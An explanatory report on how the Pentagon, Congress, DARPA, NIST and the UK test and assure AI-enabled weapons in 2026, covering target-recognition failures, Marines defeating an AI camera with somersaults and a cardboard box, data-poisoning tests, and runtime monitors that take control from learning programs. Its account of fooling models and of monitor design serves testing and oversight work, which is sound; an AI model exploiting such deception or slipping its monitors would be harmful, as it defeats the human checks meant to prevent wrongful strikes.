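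Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' use of human judgement. He listed six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow recommendations from targeting software, and how the department would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon group developing such weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

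His other two questions were about deliberate sabotage. Gallego feared that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. A test against an enemy who only wants to hide radar trucks would not cover this, so the testers would also need an opponent who tries to make the drone attack the wrong target.

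The 90 days ended on 3 September. In early December 2026, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the result, but it would then have to brief the congressional committees.

### The testing standard in the 2027 defence bill

Five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. The draft would codify the review process and specify "validation and testing requirements", according to a summary quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). If it passes, an administration would need Congress to change those provisions, whereas it can rewrite a directive by itself.

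The draft keeps the testing language of the directive's Section 3 almost unchanged, including the word "ensure". According to the Arms Control Association, it would require DOT&E to ensure that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. The Pentagon had asked to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

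Other parts go beyond the 2023 text. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Those records could help testers a great deal. If the drone locked on to a weather truck and broke off at the last moment, a tester counting only unintended engagements would miss a useful warning.

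The draft also prohibits lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would turn the directive's central phrase into a legal limit. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the draft does not describe what such judgment would look like, although the list of required controls makes the phrase more specific than it was. Basumallik and colleagues found that the draft does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the reviews in an emergency.

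The same bill may also weaken independent testing by permitting a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the bill, describes the head of that command as the main operational test authority for such systems. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense more cautiously that the command would receive "some test and evaluation authorities". If the command's purpose is to get autonomous weapons to the troops quickly, its head will want the tests to go well. The Blue Ribbon panel made the same complaint about the Army in 1970. DOT&E would then be the main check on the head of the command.

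The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year after the bill becomes law to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

By 15 October, the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits on military AI.

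The Pentagon was meanwhile preparing its own version of the new command, which Hegseth had announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan, dated 30 November, to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year. The officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The milestones Vincent lists include nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and having the command ready for initial operations by October 2027, but not a new Directive 3000.09.

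## Testing weapons that learn, 2015 to 2026

The Pentagon's office for developmental testing held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* web page. During those years developers increasingly replaced hand-written rules with machine learning, especially for recognising objects in pictures. Testers could still count a drone's hits on a range, but the count was harder to interpret because machine learning makes it harder to rely on two of the assumptions behind any test claim: that trials resemble real use, and that the system tested is the system fielded.

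### Rules that nobody wrote

An older version of the radar-hunting drone might recognise its target by a rule in its code, such as that the truck must be seven to nine metres long and have a rotating antenna on the roof. A reviewer can read that rule and think of trucks it would misidentify. With machine learning, engineers train a model on thousands of labelled pictures of radar trucks and other vehicles. The trained model may consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule from them.

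The model's behaviour therefore depends on which pictures the engineers had. If nearly all of them show trucks from the side in summer, the model may do badly in snow or from overhead, although a person would still recognise the truck. Makers of driverless cars deal with this by collecting more data. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the example of Waymo, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. No one has comparable footage of an enemy's radar trucks. Developers can generate artificial pictures instead, but someone must check that the artificial trucks look enough like real ones.

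The model may also change between the test and the battlefield. Training involves chance, so engineers who train twice on the same data can get two different models, as the Department of Defense warns in its manual on AI-enabled systems. They may then have to compress the model to fit a small drone's computer. Steckler estimates that the best object detectors for such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, so a laboratory score is poor evidence of how the model will perform on the drone.

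Later updates raise the same problem, and they are coming faster. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, recalled that the Air Force used to upgrade its large command systems every couple of years, which left time for a full series of tests. He expects AI updates within "hours and days", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Schmidt and Guertin, both former directors of DOT&E, note in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025) that the Navy has already shown that it can update combat software during a deployment.

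### Confident and wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well when its data came from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It was right only about 25 percent of the time with data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

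The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed together, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. A designed experiment covering all eight combinations could have separated their effects. Still, the trial exposed a serious fault, and testers did not need to understand the inside of the model to find it. Weapons testing works best on faults like this one, because testers can think of a new condition, create it and score the answers against the truth.

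Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which stayed at about 90 percent. A commander who believed that figure would have expected about 10 wrong answers in 100 but gotten about 75. Designers may also use confidence as a safeguard, for example by letting the drone attack only when its confidence is above 85 percent. That safeguard does nothing if the drone's confidence is 90 percent even when it is usually wrong.

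Once testers have scored a model's answers, they can check for false confidence with little extra work. They group the answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. About nine in ten of the answers given with 90 percent confidence should be correct. Testers have to repeat the count in each new condition, since a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy well from one angle and badly from another.

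Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on target recognition. He gave round figures in a talk, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

### Marines in a cardboard box

A camera angle may change by accident, but an enemy will deliberately look for conditions that defeat the software. Steckler mentions US Marines who fooled an AI camera, a story Paul Scharre tells more fully in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected from about 300 metres away. Two somersaulted the whole distance, two crept along under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

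The engineers had trained the system on people walking, so testing it with a thousand more walking Marines would have revealed nothing about this weakness. They found the weakness because they let people who wanted to win try whatever they liked, which is the old argument for having a live opponent in operational tests. The engineers could then add pictures of Marines in boxes to the training data. But the next squad would think of something else, so a contest like this is much better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none remain.

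Armies are already practising this kind of deception. Steckler describes inflatable and plywood decoys in Ukraine, and reports that China is training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in algorithms. The Department of Defense manual requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include attempts to deceive the model, extract information from it, and "poison" it by tampering with the data it learns from.

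Software that only advises people can also make convincing mistakes. In a September 2025 Air Force trial that Breaking Defense (2025) covered, AI produced battle plans faster than people did, but some were wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports a similar mixture of useful and invented output from targeting aids. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems excludes such decision aids because they do not physically act, though a false target from one can lead to a mistaken strike just as a drone's own error can.

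### What the test office reports

DOT&E's summary figures cover all kinds of weapons and do not separate out those that learn, but they show how often tests fall short of the two assumptions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates testing as adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. In some cases the tested system did not represent the fielded one, and in others troops received the system before any operational test. Ten of the office's 28 system evaluations that year had too little data for a full judgement because they drew on early testing or early fielding.

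DOT&E could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them (36 percent) effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop could be due to chance. If the underlying rate were still 53 percent, DOT&E would find four or fewer of 11 systems effective about one time in five.

The office had been more specific about AI a year earlier, in DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The acting director, Raymond O'Toole, wrote that dedicated operational tests alone could not adequately test complex software and AI models. He wanted testing of weapons "built to change over time" to begin earlier and continue after fielding. This was a large concession, because Congress had created the office to oversee those dedicated tests.

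### Data the developer never sees

The DOT&E manual of December 2024 adapts the old rule that developers should not judge their own work. A model can score perfectly on pictures it has already seen without being able to recognise anything new, so the manual requires several sets of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Yes |
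| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model on the same examples | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers measure performance on new examples | No |

The independent set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar and misleading inputs. For the radar-hunting drone, it might contain photographs of trucks in snow, trucks under netting and inflatable decoys. Testers are also supposed to measure how much this set differs from the training data and how closely it matches the place where the unit will fight. They would then give little weight to a high score on near-copies of the training pictures.

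A secret test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers submit 20 versions of a model and learn the score each time, they can gradually fit the model to pictures they have never seen. This may be one reason the manual says the independent set should grow.

Keeping developers and testers apart also makes machine learning harder to test. Many research methods for testing it do not suit the Pentagon because one organisation builds the system and another tests it, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024). A researcher who trains a model can inspect its data and settings, while a government tester may receive a finished product without access to either. The manual's remedy is to write contracts that guarantee access, including to the training data, the model's design and its trained weights.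 A programme office that forgets to ask for these before signing may have to pay for them later, or do without.

### A fighter aircraft with a learning program aboard

The Air Force's X-62A shows how testers move a learning system from a simulator to the real world. It is a two-seat F-16 with a computer that can make it handle like other aircraft. Since December 2022 the Air Force has also used it to test programs that learned to dogfight.

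The programs began in simulation, where they could crash any number of times without harm. In a simulated contest in 2020, the winning program, trained by reinforcement learning, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can provide.

Josh Wallin studied defence testing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At his study's launch, he said that the software stopped performing as it had in the simulator when it flew a real aircraft with a test pilot ready to take over. Many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the engineers made the pilots switch the software off and end the test, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The simulation did not include a pilot who could be frightened, so the software was not penalised for flying in a way that a pilot would not tolerate.

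A pilot who can't tell a brilliant manoeuvre from a malfunction has good reason to intervene, even if this looks like a failure of nerve, and an aircraft that its crew keeps switching off is no use to a unit. Under the manual on AI-enabled systems, testers should find out whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to respond. A good model can do badly on these measures if its display is confusing, and a display that shows 90 percent confidence in a wrong answer is worse than a blank one. DOT&E says surveys are often the only way to learn about workload and frustration, so the evidence is more subjective than a count of hits.

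The X-62A team alternated between work on the ground and test flights. By the Pentagon's account, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and in September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over, and the Air Force did not say who won. Everstine's *USAF AI Vs. Human ‘Dogfights’ Show Progression Of Autonomy Tests* still lists basic technological readiness among the hurdles to fielding large numbers of uncrewed fighters.

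An official quoted by The Air Current said that all the flight tests had been "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. That rating covers the whole system, including the pilot who can switch the software off. An uncrewed aircraft with the same software would need its own evidence. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a company that took part, presents the lessons as a basis for several AI aircraft fighting together. That is also a new condition, because each aircraft would have to respond to the others.

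The manual on AI-enabled systems excludes reinforcement learning, so the Pentagon's operational testers do not yet have settled rules for the kind of learning involved in its best-known flight tests of AI.

### Checking the simulator

The army wanted 322 flights of its radar-hunting drone but could afford only 60, and it hoped a simulator would replace the other 262. To check the simulator, the testers first run the 60 planned flights in it and record its predictions. Suppose it predicts hits on 90 percent of daytime flights and 80 percent of night flights. The testers then fly the drone 30 times by day and 30 times at night. It hits 27 times by day, as predicted, but only 18 times at night, instead of the predicted 24.

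If the simulator were right about night flights, a result that poor would occur less than once in a hundred tries. The testers can keep using it for daytime conditions close to the ones they flew, while engineers find out what it gets wrong about darkness. After the engineers correct it, the testers need new night flights to check it, because a simulator adjusted to fit the first 30 will match those 30 even if it is wrong about other night flights.

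Live flights are a much weaker check on rare events. The army tolerates one wrong attack in 200 flights. A drone at that limit has a 74 percent chance of making no wrong attack in 60 flights, and one that makes wrong attacks twice as often still has a 55 percent chance. The army wanted the other 262 flights to test for wrong attacks, but the 60 flights can hardly show whether the simulator predicts them accurately.

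In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one longer-term test strategy because neither included enough resources to check its simulations. These checks also need realistic models of the enemy, which are scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* notes that recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. In the same chapter, DOT&E asks for simulated ranges where autonomous systems can run their real software and hardware under realistic conditions.

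### A simpler controller in reserve

The guidebook on autonomous systems lists runtime assurance among its methods. Runtime assurance pairs a monitor with a simple backup program, and could keep the radar-hunting drone inside its search area.

The hard part is deciding when to hand over. Suppose a learning program may not take its aircraft below 1,500 metres. A monitor that waited until 1,500 metres would act too late, because a diving aircraft needs room to pull out. If the aircraft is descending at v metres a second, the handover takes t seconds, and the backup program can then slow the descent by a metres a second every second, the aircraft will lose

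v·t + v²/(2a)

metres before it levels off. The first term is the height lost during the handover. The second is the height lost in the pull-out itself.

In an invented example, the handover to a backup takes one second, and the backup then slows the descent by 25 metres a second every second. An aircraft descending at 100 metres a second loses 100 metres during the handover and another 200 before it stops descending, so the monitor must take over by 1,800 metres to keep it above 1,500. At 200 metres a second, the aircraft loses 200 metres and then another 800, so the monitor must take over by 2,500. A real monitor would also add a margin for altimeter errors, but if engineers make the margin too wide, the monitor will keep interrupting manoeuvres that would have been safe.

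This arrangement lets engineers retrain the learning program every week without losing the evidence that the aircraft stays above 1,500 metres, because that claim depends on the monitor and the backup program. They still have to test the handover, since a backup that works in level flight may fail if it takes over while the aircraft is upside down. The X-62A has safeguards of this kind. It returns to its ordinary controls if an experimental program exceeds set limits, and the pilot can switch the program off at any time.

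A monitor does little to prevent a weapon from misidentifying its target, as happened with the Tornado. The 2021 target recogniser could have been wrong three times in four while staying inside every limit on height, speed and position.

### Testing that continues after fielding

Retraining a model can make it worse at something it used to do well. Suppose an update to the drone raises its recognition of radar trucks under netting from 60 to 90 percent, but lowers its recognition of one older type from 95 to 75 percent. If netted trucks make up half the test pictures and the older type a tenth, the average score rises by 13 points. A tester who looked only at the average would approve the update, and a unit facing the older trucks would have a worse weapon. Testers therefore rerun old tests on every new version and compare the results condition by condition. Steckler describes a real case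 in driverless cars, where training on crash data produced evasive manoeuvres so violent that they caused more crashes.

The model can also become less accurate without changing. If the enemy repaints its trucks or winter arrives, the drone's pictures will look less and less like the ones the model was trained on. Software can detect this "data drift" by comparing new pictures with old ones, even when nobody has labeled the new ones. But to find out whether the drone now makes more mistakes, somebody still has to label a sample of the new pictures and score the model on them.

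The Department of Defense requires programme offices to plan, before fielding a system, how they will retest it, including the criteria that will trigger new tests. Its testers must support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance drops. CNAS (2024) likewise recommends a way to roll back changes, especially in high-risk autonomous weapons. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats evaluation as ongoing work for models that developers keep revising, and calls for testers to be involved early.

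All this depends on records from the field, and wartime records are poor. A drone that dives on a truck destroys its camera, and smoke may hide what it hit. If a drone fails to detect a radar truck and flies past it, the mistake goes unrecorded. Better storage would at least preserve what the sensors collect. Steckler quotes a Navy official who said the service captures only a tiny share of the data from its warships, and an Army manager who found the Army's data scattered and unlabelled.

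Shanahan doubts that every update can go back to a central test facility during a war. He suggested training some members of fighting units to test AI themselves, perhaps wearing a patch to show they are qualified. These testers would have a strong interest in finding faults that could kill them. But they would also be tired and short of time, and their commander might urgently want the new version.

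### What outside reviewers found missing

In 2021 a national commission on AI concluded that "an entirely new type" of testing would be needed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study for the Air Force, quotes that judgement. The older methods are more useful than this suggests, since a new camera angle and a squad of Marines were enough to expose serious faults. A harder question in the study is how much testing is enough over a system's whole life. The National Academies also warn that errors could cascade when AI systems pass information to one another across weapons and networks. Tests of each system alone would miss these cascades.

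Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) concentrates on practical gaps in testing. One is "hidden AI", where a contractor uses machine learning in part of a system without the testers knowing. The testers might then treat a retrained component as a routine software update and skip the tests it needs. The study recommends requiring contractors to disclose such parts. It also finds that technical measures of a model may not match performance in the field. For example, a drone could recognise 98 percent of trucks in photographs but reach real trucks too late to hit them.

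CNAS wants the Pentagon to give its testers and contractors shared, validated simulators so that each programme does not build its own. It also wants operators involved early, which might have warned the engineers working on dogfighting about the pilots. Wallin worries about process for its own sake, however, and does not advocate testing everything heavily. He thinks a personnel system with some AI in it should face different tests from a weapon.

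The Pentagon has accepted much of this kind of advice. GAO recommended that the services involve testers in buying strategies, test in repeated rounds and seek users' views throughout. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. But in January 2025 testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies, according to the test office's own account, reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025).

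### Cutting the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Defense Department expected to save more than $300 million a year. It later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association.

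The department's case against duplicate testing is reasonable. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E itself supported combining contractor, developmental and operational tests so that testers could collect useful data earlier and repeat less work. Combined testing is even more attractive for learning systems, because evidence from one big test at the end goes out of date quickly. But it needs independent people who can tell which of the contractor's data to trust, and the department was cutting those people.

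The early evidence favours the critics. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that a GAO audit published on 30 June 2026 found that the staff cuts limited the "depth and breadth" of DOT&E's oversight. DOT&E had 173 programmes on its list in 2025. According to Legis1, DOT&E staff told the auditors that the loss of expertise could let weapons reach troops with unresolved problems. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also describes a mismatch between the speed of fielding and the capacity to test. The auditors identified a risk but did not show that a particular faulty weapon had got through, and such cases would take time to appear.

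In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, judged the halving of DOT&E more harshly, as a signal that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster without the rigorous checks it had built up since the 1980s. Steckler, who wants the military to adopt AI faster, also opposes deep cuts to its testing capacity. He argues that troops will use AI systems only as far as they trust them, so weaker testing could slow adoption.

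Outsiders will have less information to settle the argument. POGO found that DOT&E had removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, and POGO published its own archive of them. DOT&E plans to study which kinds of expertise the testing workforce lacks after the reductions.

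## How testing language reached research funding and civilian AI policy

In August 2017, two years after the Pentagon's testers held their first workshop on autonomous systems, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened a programme called Assured Autonomy to find ways to depend less on physical tests. DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency and pays outside teams to attempt risky research. Its call for proposals, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), sought better technology for the "continual assurance" of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems. These are machines, such as drones or driverless cars, controlled by software, some of which learned its behaviour from data.

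### What a funded team had to show

The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, explained in DARPA's (2017) announcement that existing assurance methods assume a system does not "learn and evolve" once people are using it. They therefore assume that the system tested is the system fielded. Counting accidents would not solve the problem either. Some developers of driverless cars wanted to show that their cars crashed no more often than human drivers. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for bidders, Neema (2017) cited a RAND study that estimated such testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

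Neema defined assurance in a footnote as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", but the programme required much more than a declaration. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary on the website of the test office, DOT&E, defines continual assurance as assurance of a system's "safety and functional correctness" that engineers give provisionally at the design stage, then monitor and update while the system runs.

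Teams were to build on the assurance case, in which smaller claims support broad ones and evidence supports the smaller claims. Neema added "conditional evidence", which supports a claim only while some assumption holds. His example was a crewless ship that had to avoid collisions and, later, trail a vessel trying to get away. Suppose one claim is that the ship gives way to fishing boats, and the evidence is a trial in which its camera software recognised 99 percent of them in clear weather. A monitor on the ship compares the camera's images with those used in training. In fog the images no longer match, so the monitor withdraws the evidence, the claim loses its support, and the ship slows or calls an operator. Officials read an ordinary assurance case before a system is fielded, but this one would also run as software on the ship.

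Bidders had to describe a sample problem and say what they would measure at the end of each of three phases, over four years in all. Neema offered these targets as an illustration:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components in the system | Not possible | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing for monitoring | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
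| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

In the last row, 10 to 100 trials would remain. By the zero-failure formula, 100 straight successes support a claim of 97 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, and ten support only 74 percent. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from simulation and mathematical proof. Any proof would cover only a model of the ship and the sea, and Neema listed the accuracy of such models among the method's limits.

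His research topics included simulations that would provoke "unanticipated behaviors". But the tools were mainly meant to provide evidence that a system met what DARPA's announcement called "explicitly stated functional and safety goals", so someone had to state those goals before a team could supply the evidence.

### Later calls, from robustness to proof

In a 2022 call for programs that combine machine learning with logical reasoning, DARPA wanted AI that was "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy". The word "therefore" implies that trust follows from assurance, so a buyer who has evidence of assurance needs no other reason to rely on the system.

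Three years later the agency returned to the older language of weapons testing. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) defines operational testing as testing in an environment that closely matches the one a system will face in a contested deployment. A red team of experts plays the adversary. The statute on operational testing requires typical military users, but this definition leaves them out. DARPA observed that the Pentagon had well-established procedures for operationally testing cybersecurity, but nothing comparable for attacks on the AI itself.

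Assurance took on a narrower meaning in February 2026, when DARPA opened CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning. Automated reasoning software draws conclusions from written rules and can show each step. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defined assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". A funded team must build a system that automatically proves each answer in steps a non-logician can follow, and that makes no more errors than the best existing system.

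One of Grosof's slides gives the example of a military rule against attacking a target "if too close to school bus". A proof could show that the drone applied this rule correctly, but not how many metres "too close" should be. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) records a harder question from a prospective bidder: if the system reports only a probability that terrorists are using a school, how high must that probability be before an attack may include a school bus? DARPA answered that the programme would concentrate on supplying probabilities and information about how reliable they were. Commanders and lawyers would have to choose the threshold, and a system could be fully verified even if they chose a bad one.

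CLARA also faces the state explosion that worried the Air Force in 2010. A complete table of probabilities for 600 yes-or-no statements would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that do not affect one another, engineers can keep a small table for each group:

60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries

The saving depends on the groups being independent. If fog can blind the drone's camera and disrupt its navigation, but the statements about these effects are in separate groups, the system will underestimate the chance that both fail at once. Another bidder pointed out that engineers often don't know the right grouping in advance. DARPA replied that it expected teams to work on learning the grouping from data.

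A separate team will verify and validate the results, as the second contractors did for missile software in the 1960s, but it will use problems, data and points of comparison that the developers propose. The team also writes new scenarios for two contests in which developers try to combine their tools, and these scenarios should be harder to prepare for.

### "Justified confidence" in 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president, and the commission brought this vocabulary from the Pentagon's research programmes into national policy. In a July 2020 memorandum, NSCAI (2020) urged the Pentagon to strengthen its "Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation capabilities" for AI with a testing framework and new testbeds. The commission's final report, released in March 2021, included a chapter on confidence in AI.

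NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of that chapter, ties confidence in AI systems to "assurances that they will perform as intended", including when they work alongside people and other machines. The commissioners doubted that traditional testing could provide those assurances, and they asked anyone in charge of an AI system, "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons later called for "sufficient confidence" without specifying how much was enough.

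The commissioners argued mainly that if AI often failed to work as designed, leaders would not adopt it, operators would not use it and Congress would not fund it. The Defense Science Board had made much the same argument in a 2016 report that Neema quoted to his bidders. On this view, testing helps get useful machines into service as well as keep bad ones out, which helps explain why officials who wanted more AI were so ready to pay for testing.

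The commissioners gave the Pentagon the task of building a culture of continuous testing. They wanted NIST, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, to lead the wider AI community in producing standards, performance metrics and tools, and to update them regularly.

### How NIST defined a valid system

NIST was already working on an AI risk framework. Congress had ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the text reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research blog. That act became law as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, about two months before the commission's final report, so the report cannot have prompted the order.

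NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* appeared in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any sector, including hospitals, banks and armies. It calls for TEVV, the Pentagon's combination of test, evaluation, verification and validation, and recommends that the people who verify and validate a model be separate from those who build and use it. NIST lists several characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness. Its diagram places "valid and reliable" at the base because a system must have this quality to be trustworthy.

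Under the definition NIST adopted, a system is valid when objective evidence confirms that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". A program that reads chest X-rays might be valid for adults in a large hospital but invalid for children, even with the same code. According to Enterprise AI World, the framework defines reliability as an item's ability to do what is required of it for a set period without failing. Both definitions assume that someone has already set the requirements. An evaluator who follows them tests whether the X-ray program does its job, which is much the same work that the testers of the radar-hunting drone did.

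### Where the testing standard stands in 2026

NIST still gives this work priority. In a March 2026 presentation, it put TEVV first among four areas where its information technology laboratory could make a critical difference (NIST, 2026). The laboratory said it aimed to strengthen trust in AI, speed up its adoption and expand American dominance, which restates the commission's argument more bluntly.

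There is no finished TEVV standard. In March 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", early proposals that it hands to private standards bodies to develop further, and chose TEVV as one of two topics. By 30 July 2026 the other topic, documentation, had a full public draft, while NIST still listed only an outline for TEVV. The proposed standard would give organisations a general framework built around requirements they set themselves, rather than concentrating on particular test methods.

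NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, is more practical. An organisation decides what it wants to learn, then designs a set of events to produce the data, much as an athletics meeting combines several contests. The draft covers language models and AI agents as well as older kinds of machine learning. NIST invited comment until 6 October on points including the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), more than three years after it had built TEVV into an earlier framework.

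Other projects are moving faster than the standard. In July, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported on a service that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers cannot see that data beforehand, the data will work much like the independent test sets in the Pentagon's manual. On 24 November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a system adds to what its users can do. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST (2026) now uses where its earlier publications used "AI".

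### Britain's "dependable" AI

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy for adopting AI safely. Its cover note refers to the need to "assure our leadership, our staff, Parliament and the public", so assurance here is partly a duty officials have to other people.

*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists sections on quality, safety, security and assurance, along with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The Pentagon's five principles also include responsibility and reliability, and its "equitable" and "traceable" principles partly overlap with the British ones on bias and understanding. A handbook from the ministry's AI centre explains how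 suppliers should apply the policy. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook treats risk as changing over a system's life and needing continuous management.

The resemblance between the British and American rules is modest evidence that defence ministries tend to favour assured performance when they write rules for AI. The two countries' forces train and buy weapons together, so the resemblance could come from borrowing, shared engineering standards or having the same problem.

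### Did the words come from weapons testing?

The documents partly support the view that weapons testers invented a way of thinking and civilian agencies inherited it. The best evidence for this would be passages copied with credit, followed by people who moved from weapons testing into civilian policy. A document's date can rule it out as a source but cannot show that anyone used it.

At the start of the chain, DARPA took the name and the problem from the weapons testers, with credit, but looked elsewhere for much of the solution. Neema's briefing quotes a passage from the Pentagon's 2015 strategy for testing autonomous systems that calls existing TEVV methods "by themselves, insufficient".

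Much of this language came from civil safety engineering. Britain has required safety cases, a close relative of the assurance case, for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s. Neema illustrated confidence in an assurance case with a picture credited to a NASA research centre. The crewless ship he described had to obey the international rules for preventing collisions, which apply to ferries and tankers as well as warships, and his cost estimate was for driverless cars.

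In a footnote, the commission credits its favourite phrase, "justified confidence", to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on systems and software that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". The phrase was later used in weapons testing. The National Academies quoted the commission's passage in their 2023 study for the Air Force, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems also uses the phrase. In the commission's summary, traditional testing is "not sufficient" to provide assurance, but in the Academies' version it is "inefficient". The commission's wording means that traditional testing needs something added to it, while the Academies' wording could mean only that it needs to be quicker.

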